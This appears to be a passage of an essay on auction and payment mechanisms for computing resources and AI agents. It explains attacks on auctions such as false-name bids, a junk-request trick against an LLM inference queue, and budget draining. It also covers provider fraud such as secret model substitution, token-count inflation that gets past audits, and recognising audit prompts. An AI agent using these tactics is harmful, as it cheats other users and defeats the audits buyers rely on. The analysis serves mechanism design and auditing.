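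Tycoon gave users a program to calculate their best bids, which depend on what others are bidding. The user sets a budget, and the program looks up the total of the other bids on each machine. It then divides the budget so that one more credit would bring the same benefit on every machine it bids on. Suppose a user has 4 credits and two machines are equally useful, with other bids totaling 1 credit on the first and 4 on the second. Spending all 4 credits on the first machine would buy 80 percent of it. The program instead bids 2 credits on each, which buys two thirds of the first and one third of the second, or the equivalent of one full machine.

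Without package bids, a researcher who needs 64 machines at once cannot make an all-or-nothing bid for them. A user's share of a machine can also shrink within seconds if others raise their bids, so someone who needs a minimum amount of memory, for example, has to bid more than the current price to be reasonably sure of getting it. Users also depend on every machine's auctioneer to charge correctly. As a defence, Tycoon relied on the user's program to track how much work each machine did per credit and stop bidding on those that did too little.

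The evidence that budgets restrain selfish users comes mostly from simulation. In *Tycoon*, Lai, Huberman and Fine simulated 100 users sharing 10 machines. When users could set their own priorities for free, they gave every task the highest one. Under heavy load, the value they got fell to zero because the machines spent their time on tasks that missed their deadlines. When users had to pay for priority from a limited income, the value stayed high. But the simulated users all followed the same budgeting formula and did not look for weaknesses in the rules.

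### When programs do the bidding

Mirage's users rarely revised a bid more than once because doing so was tedious, but tedium would not limit AI agents. Mirage already had a command-line tool for automating bids, so even a simple program could have changed a bid before every hourly clearing. None of these systems had AI agents as users, but their rules give a good idea of what such agents could do.

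Automatic bidding would solve one of Mirage's problems. The user who valued a package at 50 units but logged out after bidding 2 could have left an agent to raise the bid when a rival appeared. The closing time would still matter, because an agent that bids in the last second leaves slower rivals no chance to respond. Auctions for agents may also have to run much faster than Mirage's did. Lai points out in *Markets are Dead, Long Live Markets* that auctions designed for people typically take hours to close, and a web server's burst of traffic may be over by then.

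Agents could also cope better with short blocks, because an agent that needs 32 hours can bid for them one at a time without getting tired. But if it has a 95 percent chance of winning each hour, independently of the others, it has only a 19 percent chance of winning all 32 in a row.

The sandwich attack would be easier for AI agents. Ng and colleagues thought the clearing calculation might take too much computation for a proxy to run, but the greedy algorithm mainly sorts a list. An agent could run its own copy on the published winning bids and test thousands of ways to split a request before submitting one. The human attacker paid 136 units, but a program that tried every split could have found the version that costs 4.

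A bidding fee would have to be high to prevent this. In the published case, the attacker made two more bids than an honest user would have and saved 63 units, so the fee would have to exceed 31 units per bid to remove the profit. The 4-unit version needs only one extra bid and saves about 195 units, so the fee would have to be at least that much per bid. A user with a 99-unit experiment could not afford to bid at that price.

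## Auctions that reward truthful bids, and where they fail

Mirage's winners paid what they had bid, so every user had a reason to bid less than the time was worth. A second-price auction removes that reason when it sells a single item, because the winner's payment depends only on the other bids. Economists have extended the idea to packages of items, and computer scientists have applied it to queues of requests and to the assignment of tasks. The proofs that truthful bidding is optimal all depend on assumptions, and an attacker can look for cases where one of them fails.

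### Why the truth is the best bid

*Open Mechanism Design* (Kang, 2008) gives two conditions that together make an auction strategyproof. First, the price a bidder faces for a given outcome must depend only on the other bids. Second, the auction must give the bidder the outcome that is best for it at those prices, according to its reported value. A false report then can't lower the bidder's price, and may leave it with a worse outcome.

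The second-price auction meets both conditions. If the coding agent bids $7 for a processor-hour, the price for the support agent is $7 whatever it bids, and it gets the hour if it bids more than that.

Kang also uses the first condition to test auctions without seeing their code. A program checks the bids, allocations and payments. If a bidder pays $7 for an hour in one round and $8 for the same hour in another, against identical rival bids, the price must depend on its own bid, which violates the condition. Finding no violation is weaker evidence that the auction complies, because a violation may appear only with a combination of bids that nobody has made yet.

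The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule applies the same principle to several items at once. The auction picks the allocation with the highest total reported value, and each bidder pays the loss that its bid causes to the others:

payment = (the others' total value in the best allocation if this bidder had bid nothing) − (the others' total value in the chosen allocation).

Suppose two processors are for sale. One bidder offers $7 for the first processor, another offers $7 for the second, and a third offers $12 for both together. The two $7 bidders win, since $14 is more than $12. If the first bidder had bid nothing, the third would have won both processors, and the other bidders would have received $12 of value in total instead of $7. The first bidder therefore pays the difference, $12 − $7 = $5, and so does the other winner. With a single item, the winner pays the second-highest bid under this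 formula.

Truthful bidding is optimal because of what the payment does to a bidder's gain:

gain = (own value + the others' total value in the chosen allocation) − (the others' total value in the best allocation if this bidder had bid nothing).

The bidder cannot affect the last term. The sum in the first brackets is total welfare, which the auction maximises if the bidder reports its true value. A false report makes the auction maximise the wrong total, so it never leaves the bidder better off than a truthful one.

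### Bids that rise while a program waits

Drexler and Miller found a different problem in 1988, when they worked out how to auction slices of processor time. A program needs the processor in order to bid for it. *Incentive Engineering* compares this to "trying to auction wakeup pills to a sleeping crowd". If the price stays above a waiting program's bid, the program never runs, so it can't detect this and raise its bid. Computer scientists call this starvation.

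Their solution was the escalating-bid auction, in which bids go up by themselves:

current bid = starting bid + rate of increase × time waited.

In every time slice, the auction runs the program with the highest current bid and charges it the second-highest bid. Bids rise over time, and programs choose among several rates of increase, which Drexler and Miller compare to escalators moving at different speeds. Suppose 20 programs repeatedly enter bids that start at zero and rise by 1 cent per slice. Each program then runs about once every 20 slices and pays about 20 cents per run. The programs take turns as they would under a round-robin scheduler, except that they pay for their turns.

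A program with urgent work can choose a bid that rises faster. Programs whose bids rise more slowly are more likely to win when the price dips, so they pay less per slice on average. A program whose task is worth only a fixed amount can enter a bid that never rises, though the task may then never run.

The auction also caps starting bids. Once a program's bid on the fastest escalator has risen past that cap, no new bid can get ahead of it. Only the finitely many programs whose bids are already higher can run first, so the program will eventually run as long as it can pay.

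Charging the second-highest bid has its own weakness because a losing bidder sets the winner's price without paying it. Suppose an auction sells two processor-hours one after the other, each worth $10 to the support agent, $7 to the coding agent and $4 to the archive agent. The support agent has a budget of $15. If everyone bids truthfully, the support agent buys both hours for $7 each. But if the coding agent bids $9.90 for the first hour, the support agent wins it at $9.90 and has only $5.10 left. The coding agent then wins the second hour for $5.10, which is $1.90 less than the hour is worth to it.

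The coding agent takes a risk in the first round. If the support agent had bid only $9, the coding agent would have paid $9 for an hour worth $7 to it. An agent that can estimate its rival's bid from earlier rounds takes less risk. A dishonest seller could use an invented bid in the same way.

Drexler and Miller wanted processor markets to limit malicious strategies and gave driving up the winner's price as their example, but their auction still allows it. As they describe it, the auction checks whether a program can pay its bid only when that bid reaches the top. A program with almost no money could therefore hold second place and raise the winner's price, at least until its own bid reached the top.

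### An auction for places in a queue

The inference auction designed by Harris and colleagues uses VCG payments to sell earlier places in the queue for a language model. It keeps requests with the same opening text, or prefix, together so that the model can reuse work stored in a cache. It orders these groups by average bid and applies the same rule to the smaller groups within them.

Suppose two requests about the same long document carry bids of 8 and 2 cents, and an unrelated request carries a bid of 6. The pair's average bid is 5 cents, so the unrelated request goes first. Welfare is the sum of the requests' values, each weighted by the share of other requests served after it, so this order gives 6 + 4 + 0 = 10 cents. Serving the pair first would give 8 + 1 + 0 = 9 cents. Ordering strictly by bid would give 8 + 3 + 0 = 11 cents, but it would split the pair, and the model might have to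 process the document twice.

The auction calculates the 6-cent user's payment by setting that user's bid to zero. The pair would then go first and get 9 cents of value, compared with 4 cents in the chosen order. The user pays the 5-cent difference and gains 1 cent.

The zeroed request has to stay in the batch for this calculation. If the auction removed it, the other requests would have fewer requests behind them, which would lower their measured value. Under the formula, the provider would then have to pay users for sending requests they had bid nothing on.

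Finding the best order takes little more than sorting the groups, so the auction can compute exact VCG payments quickly, which was impractical with Mirage's more flexible packages. The restriction to whole groups loses at most half of the achievable welfare. Reversing an allowed order gives another allowed order, and the welfare of the two adds up to the total of all the bids. At least one of them must therefore achieve at least half of that total, and no order can exceed the full total.

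In the experiments, the auction's advantage over an ordering that ignored bids grew with batch size. On one workload, the auction raised welfare by 1 percent with 32 requests per batch and by 12 percent with 1,024.

Ordering purely by bid increased delay twelvefold at worst, but on another workload it made the average wait for the first word of an answer only 2.4 times as long. On a workload small enough to fit in the cache, keeping groups together saved no time and reduced welfare by 20 percent. The values in these tests were artificial and the bids were truthful, so the results don't show how the auction would perform if users looked for loopholes.

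The proof that truthful bidding is optimal takes the set of requests as given, which leaves at least one loophole. The following new calculation applies the auction's formulas to a case that Harris and colleagues do not analyse.

A batch contains a rival's request worth 10 cents and an attacker's request worth 6 cents. The rival goes first, and the attacker gets no value and pays nothing. The attacker then adds a junk request that shares the rival's prefix and bids zero on it. This lowers the average bid in the rival's group to 5 cents, so the attacker's real request goes first. If the attacker's bids were all zero, the rival would get 10 cents of value. It now gets 5 cents, because only one of the other two requests comes after it. The attacker pays the 5-cent difference for a place worth 6 cents, so it gains 1 cent, before any ordinary charge for processing the junk request.

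Adding more junk requests makes the place cheaper. With four junk requests, the group's average falls to 2 cents, and the attacker pays 2 cents and gains 4. Every bid in the attack is truthful, because the junk requests are worth nothing to the attacker.

The attacker has to know or guess how the rival's prompt begins and get a junk request into the same batch. This would be easier if agents used a common template or read the same public document. The main obstacle is the ordinary charge for the junk request. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1,000 tokens cost 1.6 cents, more than the 1-cent gain. But the auction model sets no minimum length for a shared prefix, so a much shorter and cheaper request could also join the rival's group. A provider could prevent that by grouping only requests that share a substantial amount of text.

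### One bidder under several names

The junk-request attack works even if the attacker uses its own name. With extra names, a bidder can also exploit an ordinary VCG auction. Suppose bidder A offers $10 for a pair of processors and has no use for just one, while bidder B values the pair at $4. If B bids honestly, A wins and pays $4.

Instead, the second bidder enters the auction as C and D, each bidding $10 for one processor. Their bids add up to $20, so they win both. If C had bid nothing, the best allocation would have been worth $10 to the others, whether the auction chose A or D. The chosen allocation is also worth $10 to the others, based on D's bid. C therefore pays 10 − 10 = $0, and D pays nothing for the same reason. The second bidder gets both processors for free, the seller loses $4 of revenue, and welfare falls from $10 to $4.

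Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, showed that VCG auctions are vulnerable to false-name bids. In one of their examples, a bidder values each of two goods at 7 and the pair at 14, while a rival offers 12 for the pair. The bidder pays 12 when bidding under one name, but 5 for each good, or 10 in total, when bidding under two. The bidder who values the goods most wins either way, so the attack here reduces the seller's revenue but not total welfare.

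No payment rule can solve the problem completely, because an auction for packages provably cannot always choose the best allocation and also make it optimal for everyone to bid truthfully under one name.

Suppose one bidder offers $12 for a pair of processors and two others each offer $10 for one processor. The two must win, since their bids total $20. Either of them should also win with a value just above $2, because that plus the other's $10 beats the $12 bid. A truthful auction therefore can't charge either of them more than about $2.

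A single bidder who values each processor at $10 could pose as these two bidders and pay about $4. To remove the incentive to do this, the auction has to sell that bidder the pair for about $4 when it bids under its own name. But then a bidder who values each processor at $5 can claim to value each at $10. It gets the pair, worth $10 to it, for about $4 and gains about $6, although the rival values the pair more and should have won.

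Yokoo and colleagues found that VCG avoids this problem if each additional bidder adds less to total value the more bidders there already are. This condition holds for identical processor-hours when no bidder values a second hour more than the first.

*Combinatorial Auctions with Decreasing Marginal Utilities* (Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan, 2002) showed that when an auction sells different kinds of items, the combined value of the other bidders must diminish, as well as each bidder's own value. Buyers who need a complete package, such as all the machines for one experiment, do not meet this condition.

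Designers can make an auction resist false names in every case, but the loss of welfare can be large. According to *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023), under minor assumptions, no such auction with m different goods can guarantee more than 2/(m + 1) of the best possible welfare, which is one fifth for nine goods. This is a worst-case limit, so such an auction may do much better on typical bids.

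False-name bids can also backfire, as *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) illustrates. Suppose another bidder, E, had offered $8 for one processor in the example with A, C and D. If C had bid nothing, D and E would have won with bids totalling $18. C therefore pays $18 minus D's bid of $10, which is $8. D also pays $8, so the attacker pays $16 for a pair it values at $4.

*Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) builds on this risk. It proves that VCG auctions still maximize welfare if every bidder follows a cautious strategy that protects its worst possible outcome first, which rules out overbidding under false names. An attacker with good information about the other bids has less reason to be cautious, as does a program that can absorb a few small losses while it experiments.

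### Collusion, shortcuts and budgets

C and D could also be two real bidders who each value one processor at $2. If both agree to bid $10, they win the pair for nothing, just as the single attacker did. But each depends on the other to keep bidding $10. If D goes back to bidding $2, C still wins but has to pay $8.

Yokoo and colleagues describe false-name bids as a very restricted form of collusion that is easier to carry out online, where a new email address costs almost nothing. A defence against false-name bids does not necessarily work against collusion between separate bidders, or vice versa. Harris and colleagues leave a collusion-proof inference auction to future work. Bidding programs may also learn to keep prices low without an agreement.

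VCG also requires the auction to find the best allocation exactly. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *IEMAS*, warn that truthful bidding is no longer a safe strategy if the auction only approximates that allocation. Suppose one bidder offers $6 for one of two processors and another offers $10 for both. A greedy algorithm that ranks bids by price per processor picks the $6 bid first, and the $10 bid no longer fits. If the auction then applies the VCG formula, the winner pays the $10 of value that the other bidder lost, so it loses $4 despite bidding truthfully.

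Charging the winner the lowest bid that would still have won can fix the problem in this example. The winner then pays $5 and gains $1. Kang lists a greedy mechanism among the known strategyproof designs, but it covers only bidders who each want one particular package, not a bidder who splits a request as Mirage's attacker did.

Even an exact VCG auction is only truthful one round at a time. To spread a fixed budget over many batches, the bidding program that Harris and colleagues designed calculates

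bid = value ÷ (1 + μ),

where μ starts at zero, rises after a batch that cost more than the agent's target and falls after one that cost less. With μ at 0.25, the agent bids 80 percent of each value.

These adjustments make the queue less efficient when agents reduce their bids by different amounts. An agent that bids 5 cents for a request worth 10 can end up behind one that bids 6 cents for a request worth 6. In simulations, the bidding programs lowered welfare by about 10 percent on average.

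Harris and colleagues prove that, over many batches, the program's average result approaches the best the agent could have achieved in hindsight. The proof assumes that values, prompts and competing bids follow a stable pattern. A rival that deliberately drains the agent's budget, as the coding agent did with its $9.90 bid, violates that assumption.

Repeated auctions also give bidders a reason to lie about when they arrived. If an hour of machine time costs $7 now and $4 in the next round, an agent that can wait does best by pretending to arrive in the next round. Kang describes auctions that prevent this with prices that never fall, but sellers then can't offer a discount when machines would otherwise stand idle.

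### Task auctions among language-model agents

Several recent systems use auctions to decide which language-model agent should do a task. IEMAS matches many requests to many agents. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) auctions the separate steps of a problem. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), agents buy unfinished work, improve it and sell it on, much as in the Hayek machine.

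| System | Who computes the bid | What buyers or winners pay | Test of strategic misreporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEMAS (Liu and colleagues) | A central hub, from predicted quality, delay and cost | Clients pay VCG prices | Four fixed bidding strategies over 100 rounds |
| Agora (Zhou and colleagues) | The framework, from each agent's corrected confidence and cost | Nothing | None |
| Sequential auctions (Gemp and colleagues) | A small trained network for each agent | Their own bid or the second-highest bid | Agents learned to underbid in first-price auctions; truthful bids were imposed in the others |

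In IEMAS, the hub predicts the quality and cost of each agent's answer to each request, then solves exactly for the matching with the highest value after costs. Liu and colleagues tested truthfulness by simulating participants who bid honestly, too high, too low or at random. The honest bidders earned the most, which agrees with the theory, but the test included no strategies that adapted to the market or used false names.

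The theorem covers only the clients. Liu and colleagues assume that agents report their costs honestly, because the hub can calculate those costs from the amount of text processed. Their proof that clients' payments cover the agents' costs depends on the same assumption. Neither result covers an agent that could inflate its reported costs.

In Agora, each agent rates its chance of completing a step correctly on a scale from 0 to 1. The framework corrects this figure using the agents' past performance and computes

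bid = (corrected confidence)^γ − β × cost,

where γ makes small differences between high confidence levels matter less and β sets the importance of cost. With γ at 1 and β at 0.5, an agent with a confidence of 0.9 and a cost of 0.8 bids 0.5. A less confident but cheaper agent, with a confidence of 0.7 and a cost of 0.2, bids 0.6 and wins.

The correction matters because language models tend to be overconfident. Without it, the auction did worse than the best single model on four of five benchmarks. On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, the single model scored 53.3 percent, the uncorrected auction 49.3 percent and the corrected auction 55.3 percent.

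These errors were honest mistakes, since Agora pays its agents nothing and gives them no reason to exaggerate. Agents paid for each task they won would have a reason. The correction might catch an agent that always exaggerates by the same amount, but an agent could build a good record on easy tasks and then exaggerate on valuable ones.

Gemp and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, had reason to avoid truthful auctions because of what they could cost the platform. They wanted each agent in a chain of resales to receive the full value that the next agent placed on its work. Under a second-price rule, the buyer may pay much less than that, and the platform has to make up the difference. At one step of a test with translation agents, the only buyer bid 88 cents and paid nothing, so the platform had to supply all 88 cents.

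Without the subsidy, the seller at that step got nothing and couldn't cover its costs. Once it went bankrupt, the agents before it lost their buyer, and the whole market collapsed. A first-price auction failed in the same way, because a buyer with no competitors learned to bid almost nothing. With four slightly different agents competing at each step, all the methods worked.

Gemp and colleagues therefore used first-price auctions for their larger tests, and their agents learned to bid less than the work was worth to them. In a simulated market for news research, the agents answered 73.4 percent of questions correctly, compared with 48.4 percent for a single controller using the same language model. When the agents learned to bid by another standard method, accuracy was only 40 percent, because they kept bidding too little as competition increased. Gemp and colleagues leave malicious bidding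 and collusion to future work.

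## Dishonest operators and sellers of computing services

The proofs that truthful bidding is optimal assume that the operator follows its own rules. In the earlier second-price auction, the support agent bid $10 for a processor-hour and owed the coding agent's bid of $7. An operator that sees the sealed bids could claim somebody else bid $9.99 and charge that instead. Unlike an outsider entering a false bid, the operator doesn't have to guess how high to bid.

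The support agent can't detect the fraud, because a real rival could have bid $9.99. If the agent comes to expect such fraud, it will bid less than the hour is worth to it, and the auction will lose its main advantage. Kang's test for prices that depend on the winner's own bid would not help if the operator adds its invented bids to the records.

Harris and colleagues' inference auction is vulnerable to the same fraud. In the earlier example, a user who bid 6 cents owed 5 cents, the loss its request caused the other users. The user can't see the other bids, so a dishonest provider could charge it 5.9 cents.

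### Auctions that an operator has no reason to rig

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) studied which auctions remove the operator's temptation to cheat. They assume that the operator talks to each bidder privately and can break any rule as long as what each bidder sees could have happened in an honest auction. An auction is credible if the operator still does best by following the rules.

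"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that, among sealed-bid auctions designed to maximise revenue, only the first-price auction with a reserve price is credible. The winner pays its own bid, so the operator can't raise the price by misreporting rival bids. But bidders have to guess what their rivals will offer.

Under some technical conditions, the only credible auction that is also strategyproof is the ascending auction, in which the price rises until one bidder remains. The operator can still pretend that a rival is bidding, but it doesn't know when the real bidder will drop out. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10, and the second-to-last bidder drops out at $7. The operator can sell for $7 immediately. If it uses false bids to push the price to $8, the last bidder has a two-thirds chance of staying in, so its expected revenue is only $5.33.

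An auction that maximises revenue can therefore combine any two of a single round of sealed bids, strategyproof bidding and credibility, but not all three. An ascending auction needs many rounds, but Akbarpour and Li note that some advertising auctions have to finish within milliseconds. A provider that auctions places in a queue for every batch of requests would face the same difficulty.

The proofs also assume that bidders' values are independent and that the operator has no private information about its own costs. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that if only the seller knows its costs, even the revenue-maximising first-price auction is no longer credible, though an ascending auction still is. Cloud companies plausibly fit this case, since outsiders rarely know what an idle machine costs them.

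### Amazon's spot market

In December 2009, Amazon began letting customers bid for spare machines in its cloud. Each customer stated the highest hourly price they would pay. The machine ran as long as that bid stayed above the spot price, and every customer paid the spot price instead of their bid. If the spot price rose above the bid, Amazon shut the machine down and didn't charge for the unfinished hour.

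Amazon said that supply and demand moved the spot price, but it didn't publish the formula. Many researchers assumed that Amazon ran an ordinary auction. In such an auction, if three machines were free and users bid 10, 8, 7 and 5 cents, the top three bidders would each get a machine and pay 5 cents, the highest losing bid.

Agmon Ben-Yehuda, Ben-Yehuda and colleagues (2013), in *Deconstructing Amazon EC2 Spot Instance Pricing*, tested that assumption on 64 price records covering eight machine types, four regions and two operating systems. They calculated the availability for each possible bid, meaning the share of time that bid would have kept a machine running. Availability rose in a straight line from a floor price to a ceiling price, where it usually exceeded 95 percent. As a fraction of Amazon's ordinary prices, the range between floor and ceiling was the same for every type of Linux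 machine within a region, and three of the four regions shared one range. Independent bids in separate markets should instead produce irregular curves that differ from one another.

The movements over time looked artificial too. Usage of three IBM clouds followed a weekly cycle, but the spot prices that the researchers compared with them did not. A short formula reproduced the price movements:

next change = −0.7 × previous change + random noise,

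with a new random draw whenever the price would have left the range. Agmon Ben-Yehuda and colleagues concluded that a hidden, changing reserve price set the spot price about 98 percent of the time. Prices rose above the range in the other 2 percent, probably because of real bids.

This is strong evidence against the ordinary auction, but it is an inference, because the researchers saw neither the bids nor Amazon's code. They write only that Amazon "probably" set prices this way. Their main data end in July 2010, and the price range had disappeared by October 2011.

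The evidence also doesn't suggest that Amazon invented bids just below the winners'. A reserve price that ignores the bids can't target individual bidders, and users gained nothing by bidding less than a machine was worth to them. Agmon Ben-Yehuda told the data-centre magazine DCD that the problem was never the reserve price itself. Amazon had said that supply and demand set its prices, and people based research and business plans on that statement. A constantly moving price can also hide that few customers are bidding.

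Users also exploited the pricing rule. Because they paid the spot price rather than their own bid, they could bid far more than a machine was worth to avoid a shutdown, expecting to pay the high price for only a few minutes. Steve Fox, whose company resells Amazon's cloud services, told DCD that such bids drove prices up as much as 1,000-fold before Amazon capped them at ten times the ordinary price.

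Amazon ended bidding for its spare machines in November 2017. Chelupati and Pary explain in *New Amazon EC2 Spot pricing model* that Amazon had previously set the price at the highest unfulfilled bid and shut down the lowest bidders first. Under the new system, Amazon adjusts prices gradually according to supply and demand. Users can still set a maximum price, but they no longer lose machines to higher bidders.

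In *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, George, Wolski and colleagues compared prices in the three months before and after the change. The average percentage increase was 37 to 61 percent, depending on the region, but the median was only about 3 to 30 percent. The average price in dollars fell in three of the four regions because some expensive machines became cheaper.

Wolski's team had written software that calculated how much users needed to bid for a 99 percent chance of keeping a machine for a day. The software stopped working because Amazon no longer disclosed how it chose which machines to shut down. Amazon's change ended the bidding wars, but users could no longer buy reliability by bidding more.

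### Selling a cheaper model than the one advertised

Spot users could test the machines they rented. A buyer of answers from a language model often sees only text, so a provider can bill for a large model and run a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this model substitution and includes cases where the provider randomly swaps models for only some requests. If the substitute costs a fifth as much to run, using it for one request in ten cuts the provider's costs by 8 percent.

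Honest providers also differ from one another, which makes detection difficult. They choose different settings for randomness and repetition, usually without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (2026), by researchers at TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test that allows for these differences:

1. The auditor sends 200 prompts and uses its own copy of the advertised model to measure how surprising each answer is.
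2. It finds the randomness setting that best fits the whole batch. Honest settings tend to shift all the answers together, while a substitute produces individual answers that remain unusual.
3. It counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations above the expected level of surprise, and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would normally produce.

The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 percent at the 26 services that the researchers classified as honest. When a substitute model wrote 10 percent of the answers, the test caught it at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It performed worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one setting with short answers, it detected that substitute only 33 percent of the time, rising to 62 percent with 400 prompts. In another setting, with longer answers, it never detected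 the substitute, even with 400 prompts.

The researchers mixed in the substitute answers themselves, so these figures don't measure how often real providers cheat. The test also requires a copy of the advertised model, so it can't be used on models whose developers keep them private.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes an earlier method, which compares each answer with many from the auditor's own copy of the model. In API-TAIL's short-answer tests, this method never detected the main substitutes at the 10 percent level. According to the earlier paper, a provider could also recognise unusual audit prompts and send only those to the real model. An audit therefore needs prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

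### Billing for tokens that the model never produced

A provider can run the right model and still overstate how many tokens it processed. Most providers charge by the token, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Tangier, Morocco" in four tokens, one of which is "Morocco". If the provider reports "Morocco" as three tokens, the total rises to six and the output charge increases by half, although the buyer sees the same words.

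*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) tested this kind of overcharging on answers to 600 chat prompts. Even if the provider reported only plausible ways of splitting the text, the extra revenue could far exceed the cost of checking their plausibility.

*Auditing Pay-Per-Token* proposes a statistical test that accumulates evidence over a series of reported token counts. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, found that a provider could still overstate its counts by about 51 percent without triggering such a test. For visible text, charging by the character would remove the opportunity to overstate, because any buyer can count characters.

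That solution doesn't work for hidden reasoning. Many models write long intermediate notes before they answer, and the provider bills for all of these notes but shows the buyer at most a summary. Hoque and colleagues examined two methods for auditing these charges. CoIn requires the provider to commit to a record of the reasoning, then scores how close sampled passages are in meaning to individual tokens and to the final answer. PALACE estimates how much reasoning an answer should have needed and flags bills that are far above the estimate.

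In experiments, a dishonest provider could inflate the hidden token count by up to 1,469 percent on average without failing CoIn's checks. That would turn an honest $100 bill into one of about $1,569. With PALACE, the figure was 247 percent when the provider also supplied the data used to train the auditor.

Both methods rely on evidence that the provider controls. A passage can be relevant to an answer even if the model never wrote it while working on that answer. Hoque and colleagues conclude that reliable audits need evidence the provider does not control, such as secure hardware that certifies what it ran, a cryptographic proof of the computation, or a third party that repeats the work.

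### Honest bills for wasteful computation

Providers can profit from wasted computation even when they bill accurately. Many models give better answers when they use more computation on each question, for example by reasoning for longer or by generating several answers and choosing the best. A provider that earns a margin on every token profits from the extra computation even if it costs the customer more than the improvement is worth.

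Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, give an example with two providers, each of which adds 25 percent to its costs. Users value each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents. The first provider can choose between two levels of computation:

| Computation | Accuracy | Cost | Price | User's gain | Provider's profit | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | $0.25 | $0.31 | $1.09 | $0.06 | $1.15 |
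| High | 90% | $1.00 | $1.25 | $0.55 | $0.25 | $0.80 |

The user would gain about 38 cents from the second provider's best offer, so the user chooses the first provider either way. That provider makes four times as much profit at the high level of computation, although welfare is 35 cents lower. Velasco and colleagues prove that when users always choose the best offer, the strongest provider uses as much computation as it can while still beating its rivals' best offer.

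They also simulated markets with real models. With nine small models that generated several answers to each mathematics question, competition led to a 16 percent loss of welfare, compared with about 0.6 percent with three reasoning models. The loss therefore depends heavily on the models and how closely they compete. The simulations assumed that every seller had the same profit margin.

Their solution is a reverse second-price auction, in which providers compete to serve a user. Each provider states the quality it will deliver and its price, and a platform picks the one with the highest value after subtracting the price. The user then pays

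payment = value of the winner's quality − net value of the runner-up's offer.

In the example, each provider does best by bidding its cost. The first provider can offer $1.40 of quality at a cost of 25 cents, a net value of $1.15, while the second can offer a net value of 50 cents. The first wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, for a profit of 65 cents. If it used more computation, it would receive $1.30, but its costs would rise to $1 and its profit would fall to 30 cents, so it chooses the efficient level of computation.

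The user doesn't necessarily benefit. In this example, the user gains 50 cents, less than the 55 cents in the wasteful market, because the provider captures all the improvement. In the main simulations, users did benefit, by 29 percent with the small models and 2.8 percent with the reasoning models.

Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that the auction requires a good way to measure quality, because providers have to predict how well their models will do and the platform has to check the results. This is feasible for much coding work but harder for open-ended questions. They also warn that the auction may be vulnerable to manipulation and collusion, because one provider's payment depends on the others' bids.

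The platform might cheat as well. If it earns a commission on payments, it could report the runner-up's offer as worth 30 cents instead of 50. The user would then pay $1.10 instead of 90 cents and could not detect this without seeing the other bid.

### Paying for work that never arrives

When payments are automatic, an agent may pay and receive nothing. Under the x402 payment protocol, a server responds to a request by stating a price, and the agent pays and sends the request again. A valid payment doesn't show that the server did the work. If the seller works first, the buyer may not pay.

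Honest participants can also lose money if the software checks the payment in one step and starts the work in another. If something fails between the steps, a buyer may be charged and get no result, and a seller may do two jobs for one payment. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, identifies this separation as a recurring weakness that better AI models cannot fix, because the fault is in the surrounding software.

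To tie payment to work, the buyer and seller first agree on the exact job, including the input, the promised model and the maximum price. The payment has to refer to that job and be usable only once. A neutral party or program can then hold the money in escrow until it receives evidence of delivery, and return it to the buyer if none arrives by the deadline.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft standard for agent commerce. In outline, a client funds a job, a provider submits the result, and an evaluator decides whether to accept it. The standard's proposers say they were responding to more than $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform without escrow or verification, although nobody has audited that figure.

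The evaluator can make mistakes or take bribes. Secure hardware could certify that the promised model ran, but the answer might still be useless. Buyers could also repeat a sample of jobs to check for cheating. If a seller gains 8 cents each time it cheats and the buyer can detect cheating by repeating one job in 20, the seller must lose more than $1.60 each time it is caught for cheating to be unprofitable. But language models can give different answers to the same question, so a mismatch on one job doesn't prove fraud.

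For purchases of a few cents, any of these checks may cost more than the likely loss, and paying in instalments is cheaper. Mao and colleagues describe a system from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo that lets agents set money aside once and release it in small amounts as a service runs. If an agent pays for a $1 job in 100 equal steps, a seller that stops working can take at most 1 cent for work it hasn't done. The buyer may still lose more than that if the unfinished job is worthless, such as a program that won't run without its last few lines.

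## Fake identities and bought reputations

A seller that takes 1 cent for work it never does can cheat thousands of other buyers the same way. Checking every job costs too much at these prices, so marketplaces usually rely on reputation. Buyers report how a seller treated them, and a seller that cheats loses future customers.

Losing a good reputation deters cheating only if the seller can't easily win customers again under another name. Suppose a seller with a good reputation makes a profit of $1 a day, and a newcomer makes nothing for its first 30 days. Starting again costs the seller $30, so it does better to stay honest than to steal $20. If newcomers find customers after only 10 days, starting again costs $10, and the seller does better to steal the $20 and open a new account.

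An ordinary online marketplace can slow the creation of fake identities by asking sellers for a bank account or business documents. An agent that trades through a blockchain wallet needs neither, and its owner can create another wallet at almost no cost. The owner can also use several wallets at once, some to sell and others to pose as satisfied customers. Computer scientists call posing as many parties a Sybil attack. In an auction, it is called false-name bidding.

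### A used-car market with invented sellers

*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market to test whether language models detect such sellers. Language models play twelve sellers and twelve buyers over 50 steps. One dishonest principal runs 3, 6 or 9 of the sellers. Its cars are all in poor condition and worth $5,000 each, but it advertises them as better and writes each seller's listings in a different style. A buyer that pays $30,000 for one of them loses $25,000.

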